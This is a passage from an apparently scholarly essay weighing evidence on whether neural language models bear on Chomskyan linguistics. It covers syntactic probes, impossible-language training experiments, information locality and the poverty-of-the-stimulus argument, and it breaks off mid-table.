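Those tests compare the probabilities of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. In one set of agreement tests that Futrell and Mahowald report, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability in every case with a plural subject and in 79 percent of cases with a singular one. But a model can get such scores without using syntactic trees. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of the agreement sentences in BLiMP, a widely used collection of such pairs, the subject is right next to the verb, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children." In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", but the subject is always the first noun. A model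 that made every verb agree with the first noun would therefore get a perfect score.

Neural networks are very good at finding shortcuts of this kind. Kodner and colleagues describe models built to answer four-option multiple-choice questions about pictures. The models scored 65.7 percent when given the picture, question and options, and 52.9 percent when given only the options.

Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, argues that linguists often test for mistakes that only a certain kind of learner would make. For example, a learner that forms questions by moving a verb to the front could naturally move the wrong one and produce "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" A language model that doesn't move anything has no particular reason to make this mistake, so we learn little from its preference for the correct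 question.

Researchers can rule out some shortcuts by controlling a model's training data. In a 2025 study that Futrell and Mahowald describe, Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on simplified English in which every verb came right next to its subject. The networks still preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are". So they hadn't simply learned to match the verb to the nearest noun, although that rule fitted all their training data. But matching the verb to the first noun would also produce "is" here, so the sentence doesn't prove that the networks build trees.

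The alternative is to look inside. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning published a method, called a structural probe, for finding trees in a network's internal activity. A network represents each word $i$ of a sentence as a vector $h_i$. They looked for a single linear transformation $B$ that would make the squared distance between any two words match the number of links between them in the sentence's syntactic tree:

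$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\approx\text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

In the syntax tree of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is one link from "are", although three words separate them in the sentence. "Cabinet" is right next to "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, because the path runs through "to" and "keys". If the transformed vectors put "keys" closer to "are" than "cabinet" is, they reflect the tree rather than word order.

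Hewitt and Manning tried this on newspaper sentences with BERT, a network Google released in 2018. The distances recovered 82.5 percent of the links in trees based on human annotation. Linking each word to its neighbours recovers 48.9 percent, and the same probe recovered 59.8 percent from a network layer with random connections. These comparisons matter because, as Futrell and Mahowald warn, too powerful a tool can find structure that isn't there. A complicated enough probe could learn to parse the sentences by itself. Grindrod notes that such results seem to contradict the philosopher Gabe Dupre, who in 2021 doubted that a model trained on linear text could yield the hierarchical structures linguists describe.

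Even so, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and see what happens to the output. In 2025 Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues did this with two models of 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Aya 23. They broke the models' activity down into features and found that the models often represented grammatical concepts, such as plural number, with the same features in many different languages. When they switched off the shared features, the accuracy of a classifier trained to detect the concepts dropped to nearly chance level across languages. They could also adjust the features to change the grammar of the models' translations as intended.

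Another 2025 study, by Boguraev and colleagues, used interventions to study how models process constructions in which a word appears far from where it is understood. In "What did the chef cook?", for example, "what" is the object of "cook". They found that the models process several such constructions with partly shared mechanisms. Generative linguists have long analysed these constructions as results of the same operation, so the finding is some evidence for their analysis from models that nobody designed to follow it.

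Other findings fit generative grammar less well. In a generative grammar, a phrase either is the subject or isn't, but Papadimitriou and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT represents subjecthood as a matter of degree, with the subjects of passive sentences less subject-like than those of active ones. Networks have learned structure that goes well beyond word order, but they don't seem to store it in the form linguists use to describe it.

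### Mice, ferrets and Marr's three levels

Resnik's commentary, the one that involves aliens, addresses the separate question of whether people represent sentences in the same way. He uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that a complete account of a system such as human vision has to describe it at three levels. A program that computes Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the two before) is a simple example.

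| Marr's level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system works out, and why | The 30th Fibonacci number |
| Algorithmic | The representations and steps it uses | Adding up from the start of the list, or splitting each problem into two smaller ones |
| Implementation | The physical parts that carry out the steps | A silicon chip, or a person with a pencil |

The program that adds from the start needs 29 additions to get to 832,040. The program that splits the problem calls itself to find the two previous numbers, then the two before each of those, and so on, making 2,692,537 calls in total. The two programs give the same answer, but an observer could tell them apart by timing them.

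Resnik thinks language models fail as models of people at all three levels. Hardly anyone disagrees about the level of implementation. Bolhuis and colleagues compare the 70 megawatts that reportedly power one data centre with the brain's 20 watts. Futrell and Mahowald answer that training the small models many linguists use costs about 36 cents in electricity. This difference in power use doesn't matter much for theories of grammar, because two machines can run the same algorithm on very different amounts of power.

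The main dispute is about the algorithmic level. Futrell and Mahowald expect some convergence between networks and brains because of what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has dozens of good solutions, but a hard problem with many constraints has few, so different systems that solve it are likely to do so in similar ways. They cite vision as a precedent. In 2014 researchers found that a network trained only to recognize objects had developed edge detectors in its early layers, and that its later layers corresponded to later stages of the primate visual system.

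Resnik replies that language is a bundle of very different problems rather than a single hard one. He also thinks that biologists have evidence of a shared mechanism before they rely on a model organism. They study tumours in mice because mice share cancer pathways with people, and influenza in ferrets because ferrets have similar lungs. Enthusiasts for language models instead infer the shared mechanism from the models' performance. He is happy to use language models as tools, for instance to estimate how predictable a word is.

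He is right that good performance isn't enough. But biologists learned which pathways mice share with people by studying mice, so his standard is a reason to examine language models rather than ignore them. Researchers have to establish the similarities between models and people one mechanism at a time.

The comparisons have had mixed results so far. Unexpected words slow readers down, and probabilities from language models predict this well in many languages. But in their commentary on the same article, the psycholinguists Nair and Phillips point to phenomena that these probabilities don't explain well, such as the trouble readers have with sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell", which make them revise their first analysis.

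Children's errors also provide evidence about how they learn verbs. Children often apply a regular rule to an irregular verb and say "feeled", and Kodner and colleagues put such errors at 5 to 10 percent of what children produce in the relevant studies. The opposite error, applying an irregular pattern to a regular verb, as in "wang" for the past tense of "wing", makes up only 0.2 percent in English. Neural networks trained on past tenses have become much more accurate since the 1980s, but they still don't reproduce this imbalance. This is good evidence that those networks learn verbs differently from children, but it doesn't show that they represent sentences differently from adults.

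Some generative linguists also object that language models have no counterpart to the distinction between competence and performance. People tend to misread "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" at first but work it out with more time, whereas early versions of ChatGPT often didn't improve when users told them to think again. As with multiplication, the objection is weaker for later models that write out their working, although these models may still make errors for different reasons than people do.

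### What an extracted explanation would look like

Futrell and Mahowald describe an ideal case in which researchers find a neuron whose value is positive whenever the first of two words c-commands the second, and negative otherwise. One phrase c-commands another if neither contains the other and the smallest larger phrase containing the first also contains the second. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject, "the keys to the cabinet", c-commands the verb because the smallest larger phrase containing the subject is the whole sentence. "The cabinet" does not c-command the verb, because the smallest larger phrase containing it is "to the cabinet", which doesn't include the verb. Finding such a neuron would show that c-command is useful for predicting text, and that a network can learn it without anyone building it in.

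To explain the network's behaviour, the account should predict how the network handles new sentences, including which ones it gets wrong, and reversing the neuron's value should also make the network choose the wrong verb. The explanation would then be like noticing that the denominator in Piantadosi's disguised equation is $r^2$. To explain human language as well, it would have to make correct predictions about people.

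Futrell and Mahowald say that no real experiment would give such a clean result, but some small cases meet the requirements for a network. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which together carry out a simple procedure:

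1. Find the names that have occurred so far.
2. Rule out any name that has occurred twice.
3. Give the name that is left.

With the other attention heads disabled, these 26 preserved 87 percent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". If the model follows this procedure, it should also do worse when the text mentions Mary a second time, and it did.

This explains something a language model does, but it doesn't explain English. The procedure makes no use of the fact that someone gives a drink *to* somebody, and few linguists would say this is how people understand the sentence. So explaining a network doesn't necessarily explain language, even when the network gives the right answer.

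Nobody has extracted a comparable account of the grammar of a whole language. Millière hopes that causal interventions, combined with careful control of training data, will help test hypotheses about human competence. Futrell and Mahowald are less confident that the algorithms will turn out to be clean, but they don't think messy algorithms would make grammar unreal. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens use atomic physics to predict exactly where a person will walk but miss that the person wants coffee. Similarly, a full description of a network's circuits that left out the notion of a subject would miss the simplest way to predict which verb comes next.

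Researchers have also relied on linguistic theory for their findings so far. Hewitt and Manning could look for trees in BERT because linguists had already worked out the tree structures of English sentences and annotated thousands of sentences with them. Kodner and colleagues end their reply to Piantadosi with this point, arguing that nobody can even tell whether a model matches human abilities without a separate theory of those abilities.

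## Whether models learn languages that humans cannot

Chomsky's theory also suggests a way to compare a network with a child without looking inside either. If universal grammar limits which languages children can learn, there must be languages that a computer could handle but no child could learn. A network that learned those as easily as English or Turkish would lack the limits that shape human languages, so it couldn't explain why we have these languages and not others. The 2023 essay claimed that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".

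This claim is the easiest in the essay to test. One clear case of a network having more difficulty learning an impossible language than a possible one would refute it. But that wouldn't show that networks learn as children do, because a network could do badly on some impossible languages and well on others.

### One sentence in five languages

Linguists have no agreed list of impossible languages, so researchers make their own by rearranging real text with rules that no human language seems to use. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its rules with the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". Most of the rules move tokens, which can be parts of words. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

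| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Full reversal | Put the tokens in the opposite order | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Even-odd shuffle | Put every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Length-based shuffle | Use one fixed random order for all nine-token sentences, another for all ten-token sentences, and so on | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
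| Word counting | Remove the verb's ending and put a marker (S for singular, P for plural) four words later | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

For simplicity, the table leaves out a marker that Kallini and colleagues inserted at a random point in the reversed sentences. They also tested a partial reversal, in which only the words after the marker appear in reverse order, and a random shuffle that uses a new order for every sentence.

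Most of these studies measure how well a network has learned a language by its perplexity on sentences it hasn't seen:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{\text{average loss}}$$

A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Except for the random shuffle, these rules don't make the text any less predictable in principle. If a rule $f$ turns each English sentence $s$ into a different string, and someone who knows the rule can always undo it, then

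$$P_{\text{new}}(f(s))=P_{\text{English}}(s)$$

A perfect predictor would therefore reach the same perplexity on reversed English as on English. When a network does worse on the reversed text, the difficulty comes from how the network learns. A random shuffle raises perplexity even for a perfect predictor, because nine different tokens can come in 362,880 orders and no predictor could foresee which one will result.

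### The study behind the link

The essay's sentence about equal facility linked to a single experiment. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and on three altered versions of the same text. They mention a 1988 precedent, in which Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that an early network for past tenses could have learned equally well to form them by reversing the verb.

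In each altered version, the change starts at a marker at a random point in the sentence. In the first version, everything after the marker runs backwards, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" ends in "apples likes barks". In the second, a random word appears 23 times before the sentence resumes. In the third, each word after the marker is replaced by the one paired with it in a fixed random list, so the same sentence ends in "and copy Simpson". Mitchell and Bowers then tested whether the network preferred the correct singular or plural verb form when the marker separated the verb from its subject. Guessing would be right half the time.

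| Training text | Correct verb form | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| English | 79.3% | 2.5 |
| End of sentence reversed | 79.3% | 1.6 |
| Word repeated 23 times | 73.2% | 4.6 |
| Vocabulary shuffled | 75.6% | 1.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the averages come from only a handful of training runs, so they are imprecise. The gap between English and the repeated words is 6.1 points, with a standard error of

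$$\sqrt{2.5^2+4.6^2}\approx5.2$$

This result is consistent with either no true gap or a true gap of ten points. The experiment shows that an LSTM can learn agreement in some very strange languages, but not that it learns them with equal ease. It measured only agreement, and it tested an older type of network than the transformer used in ChatGPT.

### Where GPT-2 does worse

Kallini and colleagues trained a transformer, the smallest version of GPT-2, from scratch on each language. They used BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words, and repeated the training five times per language from different random starting points. They measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. After about 500 training steps, perplexity differed clearly between the languages. It was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the length-based shuffles.

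*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports exact perplexities for a GPT-2 of about the same size on the same corpus, and for several larger models. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity on each language exceeded perplexity on its control, calculated from those figures. The controls are ordinary English, or English with the same markers in a natural or harmless place.

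| Language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84 | 92 | 34 | 39 |
| Length-based shuffle | 58 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Word counting | 32 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Partial reversal | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Token counting | 8 | 0 | not reported | not reported |
| Full reversal | 1 | 0 | not reported | not reported |

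The top row is weak evidence, since any learner must do badly on random text. The next three rows are enough to refute "equal facility" for GPT-2, because each of those rules is fully reversible and GPT-2 still did about 30 to 60 percent worse.

GPT-2 learned the counting rules to some extent. Kallini and colleagues found that networks trained on these rules had developed modular mechanisms for applying them, even though no human language uses such rules. Networks trained on the natural version, with the marker right after the verb, reacted more strongly to errors in marking.

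However, the linguist Tim Hunter pointed out a flaw in this comparison in 2025, as Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. One rule counts words and the other doesn't, but the counting rule also separates the marker from its verb. The 32 percent gap could therefore reflect the counting, the distance or both, and related words often stand far apart in human languages.

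Leivada and colleagues tested eight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and replaced the last two words with "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". In seven of the eight models, ungrammatical endings like "water cold" lowered the probability about as much as odd ones like "cold tears". In all eight, nonsensical endings like "cold laptops" lowered it more. Leivada and colleagues take this as evidence against Hu and colleagues, who hold that the probabilities of paired sentences can reveal what a model knows about grammar. But the experiment provides little evidence about impossible languages, because none of the models had trained on one and "water cold" puts the noun before the adjective, as Spanish normally does.

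In a smaller study, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained GPT-2 on BabyLM and got a final loss of 2.81 for English and 3.54 for reversed English, which means about twice the perplexity. They also tried a language that puts "NOT" at the start of a sentence with an even number of words and at the end of one with an odd number. On a corpus of 10,000 simple sentences, its loss was nearly double that of English (1.63 against 0.83), but on BabyLM its loss was slightly lower. Their LSTMs showed little difference between languages. Wang and Ma trained each network only once, and they warn that this rules out statistical conclusions. The doubled perplexity for reversed English needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, especially since Jia and colleagues found a gap of 1 percent.

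### Whether the gap closes in larger models

Jia and colleagues conclude from their table that larger models master impossible languages by relying less on grammar and more on meaning. This would fit what Chomsky told Marcus in 2023, that better models would also get better at the languages people can't acquire.

Their evidence for an effect of size is weaker than it looks. The smallest Qwen model has much smaller gaps than a Llama model with six times as many parameters, so something other than size must matter a great deal. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the length-based shuffle stayed at about 22 percent from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and fell only in the largest model.

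The larger models had also been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered languages, while Kallini's networks had never been trained on normal English. A person who knows English can learn to read it backwards with some practice, and nobody would take this as evidence against universal grammar. Similarly, the results for Llama and Qwen show how well a model already trained on English can adapt to an altered version of it. To find out whether size removes the bias, researchers would have to train the large models on impossible languages from the start.

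### Twelve languages, then nine

English might be a special case. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that every network trained on the same content. The English text had about 10 million words, and they trained each network three times. They first repeated Kallini's experiment at this smaller scale and got the same ranking of the altered languages.

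For 11 of the 12 languages, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every point checked. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity than real Italian, but the difference wasn't significant. Some of the gaps shrank as training went on, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

A stricter test compared every real language with every impossible one. Chomsky once imagined a Martian linguist who concludes that people on Earth all speak a single language with minor variations. If a network shared our biases, one might expect all the real languages to be easier for it. GPT-2 didn't pass, because real Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled within windows of three tokens. A classifier that used perplexity to separate real from impossible languages scored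 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

The stricter test is too demanding because perplexity depends on how many pieces a tokenizer splits words into and how much choice a language gives its writers, and neither affects whether children can learn the language. Comparing each language with its own altered versions is much fairer, and in that comparison GPT-2 usually did better on the unaltered language.

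Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a different result even with the fairer comparison. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages and altered each language in six ways. The real language had the lower perplexity on average in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give ($p=0.892$). Most of the learning curves nearly coincided. Real languages differed from each other far more than from their own altered versions.

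| Alteration | Languages in which the real version was easier |
|---|---|
| Swapping neighbouring tokens | 8 of 9 |
| Full reversal | 2 of 9 |
| Swapping the first and third tokens | 2 of 9 |
| The other three combined | 16 of 27 |

Two of these rows are less surprising than they seem. Swapping the first and third tokens leaves the rest of the sentence alone, so it could hardly make much difference, and full reversal had also made almost no difference to Jia's GPT-2. Counting wins also treats a tiny difference as equal to a large one. But the results do conflict with the earlier studies, because the other three alterations include the length-based shuffle, which had clearly hurt GPT-2 in those studies.

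Ziv and colleagues used a simpler tokenizer that splits text at spaces and, unlike Kallini, didn't raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They argue that a claim about learning biases shouldn't depend on such settings. This is a good argument, but it also applies to their own claim that GPT-2 has no bias toward real languages. Until someone trains the same network on the same text with both sets of settings, the best reading is that GPT-2 has such a bias and that its strength depends on details of training.

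### English with its prepositions at the end

Some languages are unusual without being impossible. According to *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025), no language has a rule that counts beyond the second position in a sentence. Other patterns are strong tendencies with exceptions. For example, languages that put the verb before its object, as English does, tend strongly to use the order "in the house" rather than "the house in". Xu and colleagues reversed five such orders, one at a time, in 100 million words of English and of Japanese. They trained GPT-2 and LTG-BERT, a network that fills in missing words, on each version.

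By the end of training, real English or Japanese had significantly lower perplexity than its altered version in only one of the ten comparisons. Over the whole course of training, English was easier than all five of its altered versions, but Japanese was easier than none. In a more targeted test, which compared sentences that differed only in the altered order, networks trained on the real language were more accurate over the course of training in all ten comparisons.

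Xu and colleagues admit that errors in their altered texts might explain some or all of this. In a sentence about someone who "was active in the rsp student wing", their program moved "was" one word to the right, when the rule should have moved it to the end. When Yang and colleagues reordered the words in noun phrases, the altered text had a lower perplexity than the original, even with orders that no known language has. They suspect that their program made the language more regular by removing exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". A rearranged corpus can thus be noisier or more regular than a real one, which makes small differences in perplexity hard to interpret.

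### Two harder languages, or all of them

Futrell and Mahowald's article cited most of these studies as evidence that transformers have biases that fit human language. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object in a commentary, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, that the article misdescribes the studies. They say that Kallini found only two impossible languages that were harder than English, one randomly ordered and the other with a different random order for each sentence length. GPT-2 learned the rest almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible language in Kallini's study was harder. Neither side is neutral, since Futrell and Mahowald co-authored Kallini's study and Bowers and Mitchell are defending their own earlier result.

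Jia's figures for GPT-2 support Futrell and Mahowald on this point. All seven altered languages had a higher perplexity than their controls, four of them by at least 30 percent, so "two" is too low. But the languages counted as "harder" ranged from 1 to 84 percent above their controls, and Bowers and Mitchell are right that reversed English was almost as easy to learn as English.

They also complain, fairly, that the article listed their 2020 experiment among the studies to consult on this difference in difficulty, although the experiment found no significant difference.

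Their main argument starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They conclude that a network's failure on some impossible languages should impress nobody, because it was bound to fail on something. But if a network learns even one language that people can't, they argue, it is not an adequate model of human learning.

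The first half of this argument proves too little, because the theorems guarantee that every learner has weaknesses but don't identify them. GPT-2 could have learned shuffled English faster than English, so the fact that it mostly learned English faster is evidence about its biases. The second half is logically sound, but it doesn't refute Futrell and Mahowald's position. They want to know which biases make language learnable, and they think the pattern of a network's successes and failures can help to show this. They don't claim that networks share all our biases or can learn only human languages. Bowers and Mitchell's argument works better against Piantadosi, who treats a trained network as a theory of human language.

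It also requires that people really can't learn the languages in question.

### People who learned an impossible Italian

Futrell and Mahowald doubt this. They cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, who taught native German speakers some Italian or Japanese in which real rules were mixed with invented ones. To ask a question, for example, the learners had to reverse the whole statement, and to negate a sentence they had to put the negative word after the third word. Futrell and Mahowald say the subjects learned this impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language. Bowers and Mitchell's commentary doesn't mention the experiment, although the two had described it in their 2020 paper.

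The learners mastered both kinds of rule, so Futrell and Mahowald are right about accuracy. But their summary leaves out two differences that the 2020 paper reports. People responded faster when they used the real rules. Brain activity also differed. In Broca's area, a region involved in language, activity increased as people learned the real rules, but it was lower in people who did better on the invented rules. This suggests that people learned the invented rules as a kind of puzzle, using abilities other than language.

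In an earlier experiment, from 1993, Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with a remarkable gift for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. Everyone learned the natural parts. Only the ordinary adults eventually learned to negate a sentence by reversing the subject and the verb, an unnatural rule but still one about structure. Nobody learned to mark emphasis on the third word of a sentence, a counting rule much like one that Musso's subjects mastered.

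Both experiments tested adults who already had a native language, so they provide little evidence about children, who are the subject of Chomsky's theory. Raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical. The evidence indicates that adults can learn some impossible rules, though perhaps in a different way from possible ones, so a test score alone can't distinguish people from networks. The difference Chomsky's argument requires would have to be in learning speed, the kinds of errors or the mechanism, and perplexity measures none of these in people.

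### Keeping related words together

If GPT-2 does have a bias, it needs an explanation, since nobody built in a rule against shuffling. The leading proposal is information locality, the tendency for parts of a text that help predict each other to be close together. In "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", "messy" is next to "books" and "He" is next to "cleans". The even-odd shuffle puts both pairs five positions apart.

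This fits the ranking in Jia's table quite well. Full reversal leaves every distance unchanged and has almost no effect. Partial reversal changes only the distances between words on opposite sides of the marker. The length-based shuffle scatters words across the sentence and does the most harm of any rule that can be undone.

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a number. Their $m$-local entropy is roughly the uncertainty that remains about the next symbol for someone who can see only the $m-1$ symbols before it:

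$$H_m=H(w_t\mid w_{t-m+1},\dots,w_{t-1})$$

This number is higher when the useful clues are more often further back. Transformers and LSTMs both did worse on languages with a higher value, in tests on altered English and on small artificial languages.

People have a reason to prefer local information, because a listener may have partly forgotten the first of two related words by the time the second arrives. Leivada and colleagues object that a transformer has no such limit, because every earlier token remains available to it. They argue that a language that is impossible for us because of our memory needn't be difficult for a network.

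McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested this directly with languages of six symbols. A simplified version of their method starts with two sequences in which each symbol helps predict the next:

```
one after the other:   A B C 1 2 3
interleaved:           A 1 B 2 C 3
```

The two lines contain the same symbols and are equally predictable to someone who knows the rule, but in the second line the useful clue is two positions back. McInnerney and colleagues interleaved more sequences to move the nearest clue as far as nine positions back. They trained GPT-2 on about 80 million symbols of each language.

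GPT-2 came within 1 percent of the best possible loss on all of them, but it took longer on the interleaved languages, and the delay generally grew with the distance. So GPT-2 has a bias towards local information, even though nothing in its memory requires one. In this experiment, the bias affected how fast it learned but not how well. The delay disappeared in DeBERTa, a network that fills in gaps using the words on both sides. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from predicting one word at a time from left to right, though GPT-2 and DeBERTa differ in other ways too. People also have to process speech in order, so they could share this cause with GPT-2.

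In *Language Re-generation*, a third group, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), took GPT-2 models that Kallini had trained on altered English and trained them further to restore the original sentences. The models perfectly restored 29 percent of short conversational sentences that had been partially reversed, 17 percent of those shuffled within windows of three tokens and 23 percent of those fully shuffled. The locality account predicts that the last figure would be the lowest. On sentences averaging more than 40 words, the model for fully shuffled text restored almost none, while the other two improved. The results on long sentences therefore support the locality account much better than those on short ones.

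Even if information locality fully explains GPT-2's difficulties, it is a different property from the one Chomsky had in mind. His theory says that grammatical rules refer to phrases and never to counted positions. A language could keep related words close together and still have rules that count positions, or it could have rules based on phrases and still allow related words to be far apart. The shuffles destroy both phrases and distances, so they can't show which of the two affects GPT-2's learning. Full reversal doesn't test Chomsky's theory well either, because a reversed English sentence has all the same phrases, so the ease with which GPT-2 learns it is weak evidence for the critique.

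### Where to put the marker

Hunter's objection points towards an experiment that could decide the question. Researchers would make two languages from the same text and separate the marker from its verb in both. In one, the marker would come after the verb's object, however long the object was. In the other, it would come four words after the verb. The two rules agree on the sentence about the bookshelf, where the object happens to be four words long. They disagree on "He cleans his desk in the morning":

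```
after the object:   He clean his desk S in the morning
after four words:   He clean his desk in the S morning
```

The researchers would choose sentences in which the marker was, on average, equally far from the verb in both languages, so that locality favoured neither. They would train networks of several types and sizes from scratch on each language, with enough runs to detect a moderate gap. They would then test whether the networks put the marker in the right place when the objects were longer or shorter than any in training. This test would be more informative than measuring perplexity over the whole text.

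People would have to learn the same two rules from examples, without explanations. Psychologists have taught artificial word orders to both children and adults, so a small version of this experiment is feasible. If people learned the rule about objects much more easily and the networks learned both equally well, Bowers and Mitchell would be right about those networks. If the networks shared the human preference, that preference would no longer be good evidence for a bias specific to language, because a general-purpose learner would have it too. If people learned both rules equally well, human languages must avoid counting for some reason other than that people can't learn it.

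## How much language a learner needs

Chomsky's main argument that children are born ignoring some kinds of rule is that they hear too little language to reject those rules from experience. His best-known example is how English speakers turn statements into questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", and a child who hears many questions like this could infer either of two rules.

| Rule | Question formed from "The man who is tall is happy" |
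|---|---|
| Linear: move the first "is" to the front | Is the man who tall is happy? |
| Hierarchical: move the main clause's "is" to the front | Is the man who is tall happy? |

Children don't seem to try the linear rule, even though it looks easier, as it does with "Can eagles that fly swim?" In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children under about four and a half got 38 percent of such questions right, and older ones got 80 percent. A common mistake was to say the verb twice, as in "Can the boy who is tall can swim?" A child who says this has picked the right verb but hasn't removed it from its old place.

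*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument that Chomsky's followers build on such cases. The sentences a child hears fit several grammars, yet children reliably settle on the same one. A general-purpose learner would have no obvious way to pick out that grammar, so they conclude that children must have biases specific to language.

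The last step is the weakest, because the bias could be general, such as a preference for the simplest overall account.

The claim about what children hear is also less certain than it sounds. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that fewer than 0.1 percent of the sentences people say to children could distinguish the two rules. If a child hears 30 million words by the age of five, in sentences averaging five words, that still allows for up to 6,000 useful examples, and whether that is enough depends on the learner.

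### What Gold and Horning proved

Some people have thought that mathematics settles the question. Norvig took Chomsky to be relying on a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967, and answered with a result that James Horning proved in 1969. The two results rest on very different assumptions about the learner's evidence.

Gold imagined a learner that hears one sentence after another forever and guesses a grammar after each. All the sentences are grammatical, and nobody tells the learner which strings are ungrammatical. Every sentence of the language eventually appears, but in any order and with any amount of repetition. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it keeps guessing the same correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

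Some languages made of laughter show why. Let $L_n$ allow up to $n$ repetitions of "ha", and let $L_\infty$ allow any number:

$$L_n=\{\text{ha},\ \text{ha ha},\ \dots,\ \text{ha}^n\}\qquad L_\infty=\{\text{ha},\ \text{ha ha},\ \text{ha ha ha},\ \dots\}$$

A devious speaker says only "ha" until the learner guesses $L_1$. The learner must do so eventually, because the language might really be $L_1$. The speaker then mixes in "ha ha" until the learner guesses $L_2$, and so on. Over time the speaker produces every sentence of $L_\infty$, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

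Horning assumed that the speaker isn't devious. In his version, the sentences come at random, with fixed probabilities that belong to the grammar, so a learner can draw conclusions from what it doesn't hear. Suppose the two sentences of $L_2$ are equally likely. After $k$ sentences that were all "ha",

$$\frac{P(\text{data}\mid L_1)}{P(\text{data}\mid L_2)}=\frac{1}{(1/2)^k}=2^k$$

After 20 sentences the ratio is over a million to one, so even a learner who strongly favoured $L_2$ at first would give it up. Horning showed that a learner who weighs grammars this way, starting with a prior probability for each, can learn probabilistic context-free grammars from grammatical sentences alone.

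Neither theorem describes how a child learns. Unlike in Gold's theorem, parents don't choose their sentences to mislead, and children don't need to end up with exactly their parents' grammar. Gold's theorem also doesn't apply if the learner never considers finite languages, which a learner could exclude without any detailed knowledge of grammar. Norvig was therefore right that the theorem doesn't rule out statistical learning. Horning's learner has unlimited time and data, and hears sentences drawn independently of each other, unlike sentences in conversation. His result doesn't specify how many sentences the learner needs, so it doesn't show that statistical learning can succeed within a childhood.

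### Sixteen thousand words a day

Yang and colleagues cite three estimates of how many words children have heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. A child who hears 30 million words in five years hears about 16,000 a day. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) write in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that large models typically train on trillions of words. At 16,000 words a day, a child would need more than 160,000 years to hear one trillion.

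The comparison isn't quite equal, because children get more than words. They see what people point at, and they can ask for things and find out whether they get them. Sight can't be essential, though, since blind children also learn to talk.

A fairer test is to give networks about as much language as a child gets, or to give them examples that fit both rules and see which one they learn.

### The walrus that will eat

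McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tried the second approach with recurrent networks, which have no built-in preference for trees. From 120,000 examples in a made-up fragment of English with 66 words, the networks learned to copy some statements and turn others into questions. The examples included no questions formed from statements like "My walrus that will eat can giggle", where the relative clause belongs to the subject. Only these statements show which rule a network has learned, because the hierarchical rule starts the question with "can" and the linear rule starts it with "will".

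The researchers tested six designs, with 100 networks per design on each of two versions of the language.

| Design | Verb it usually put first |
|---|---|
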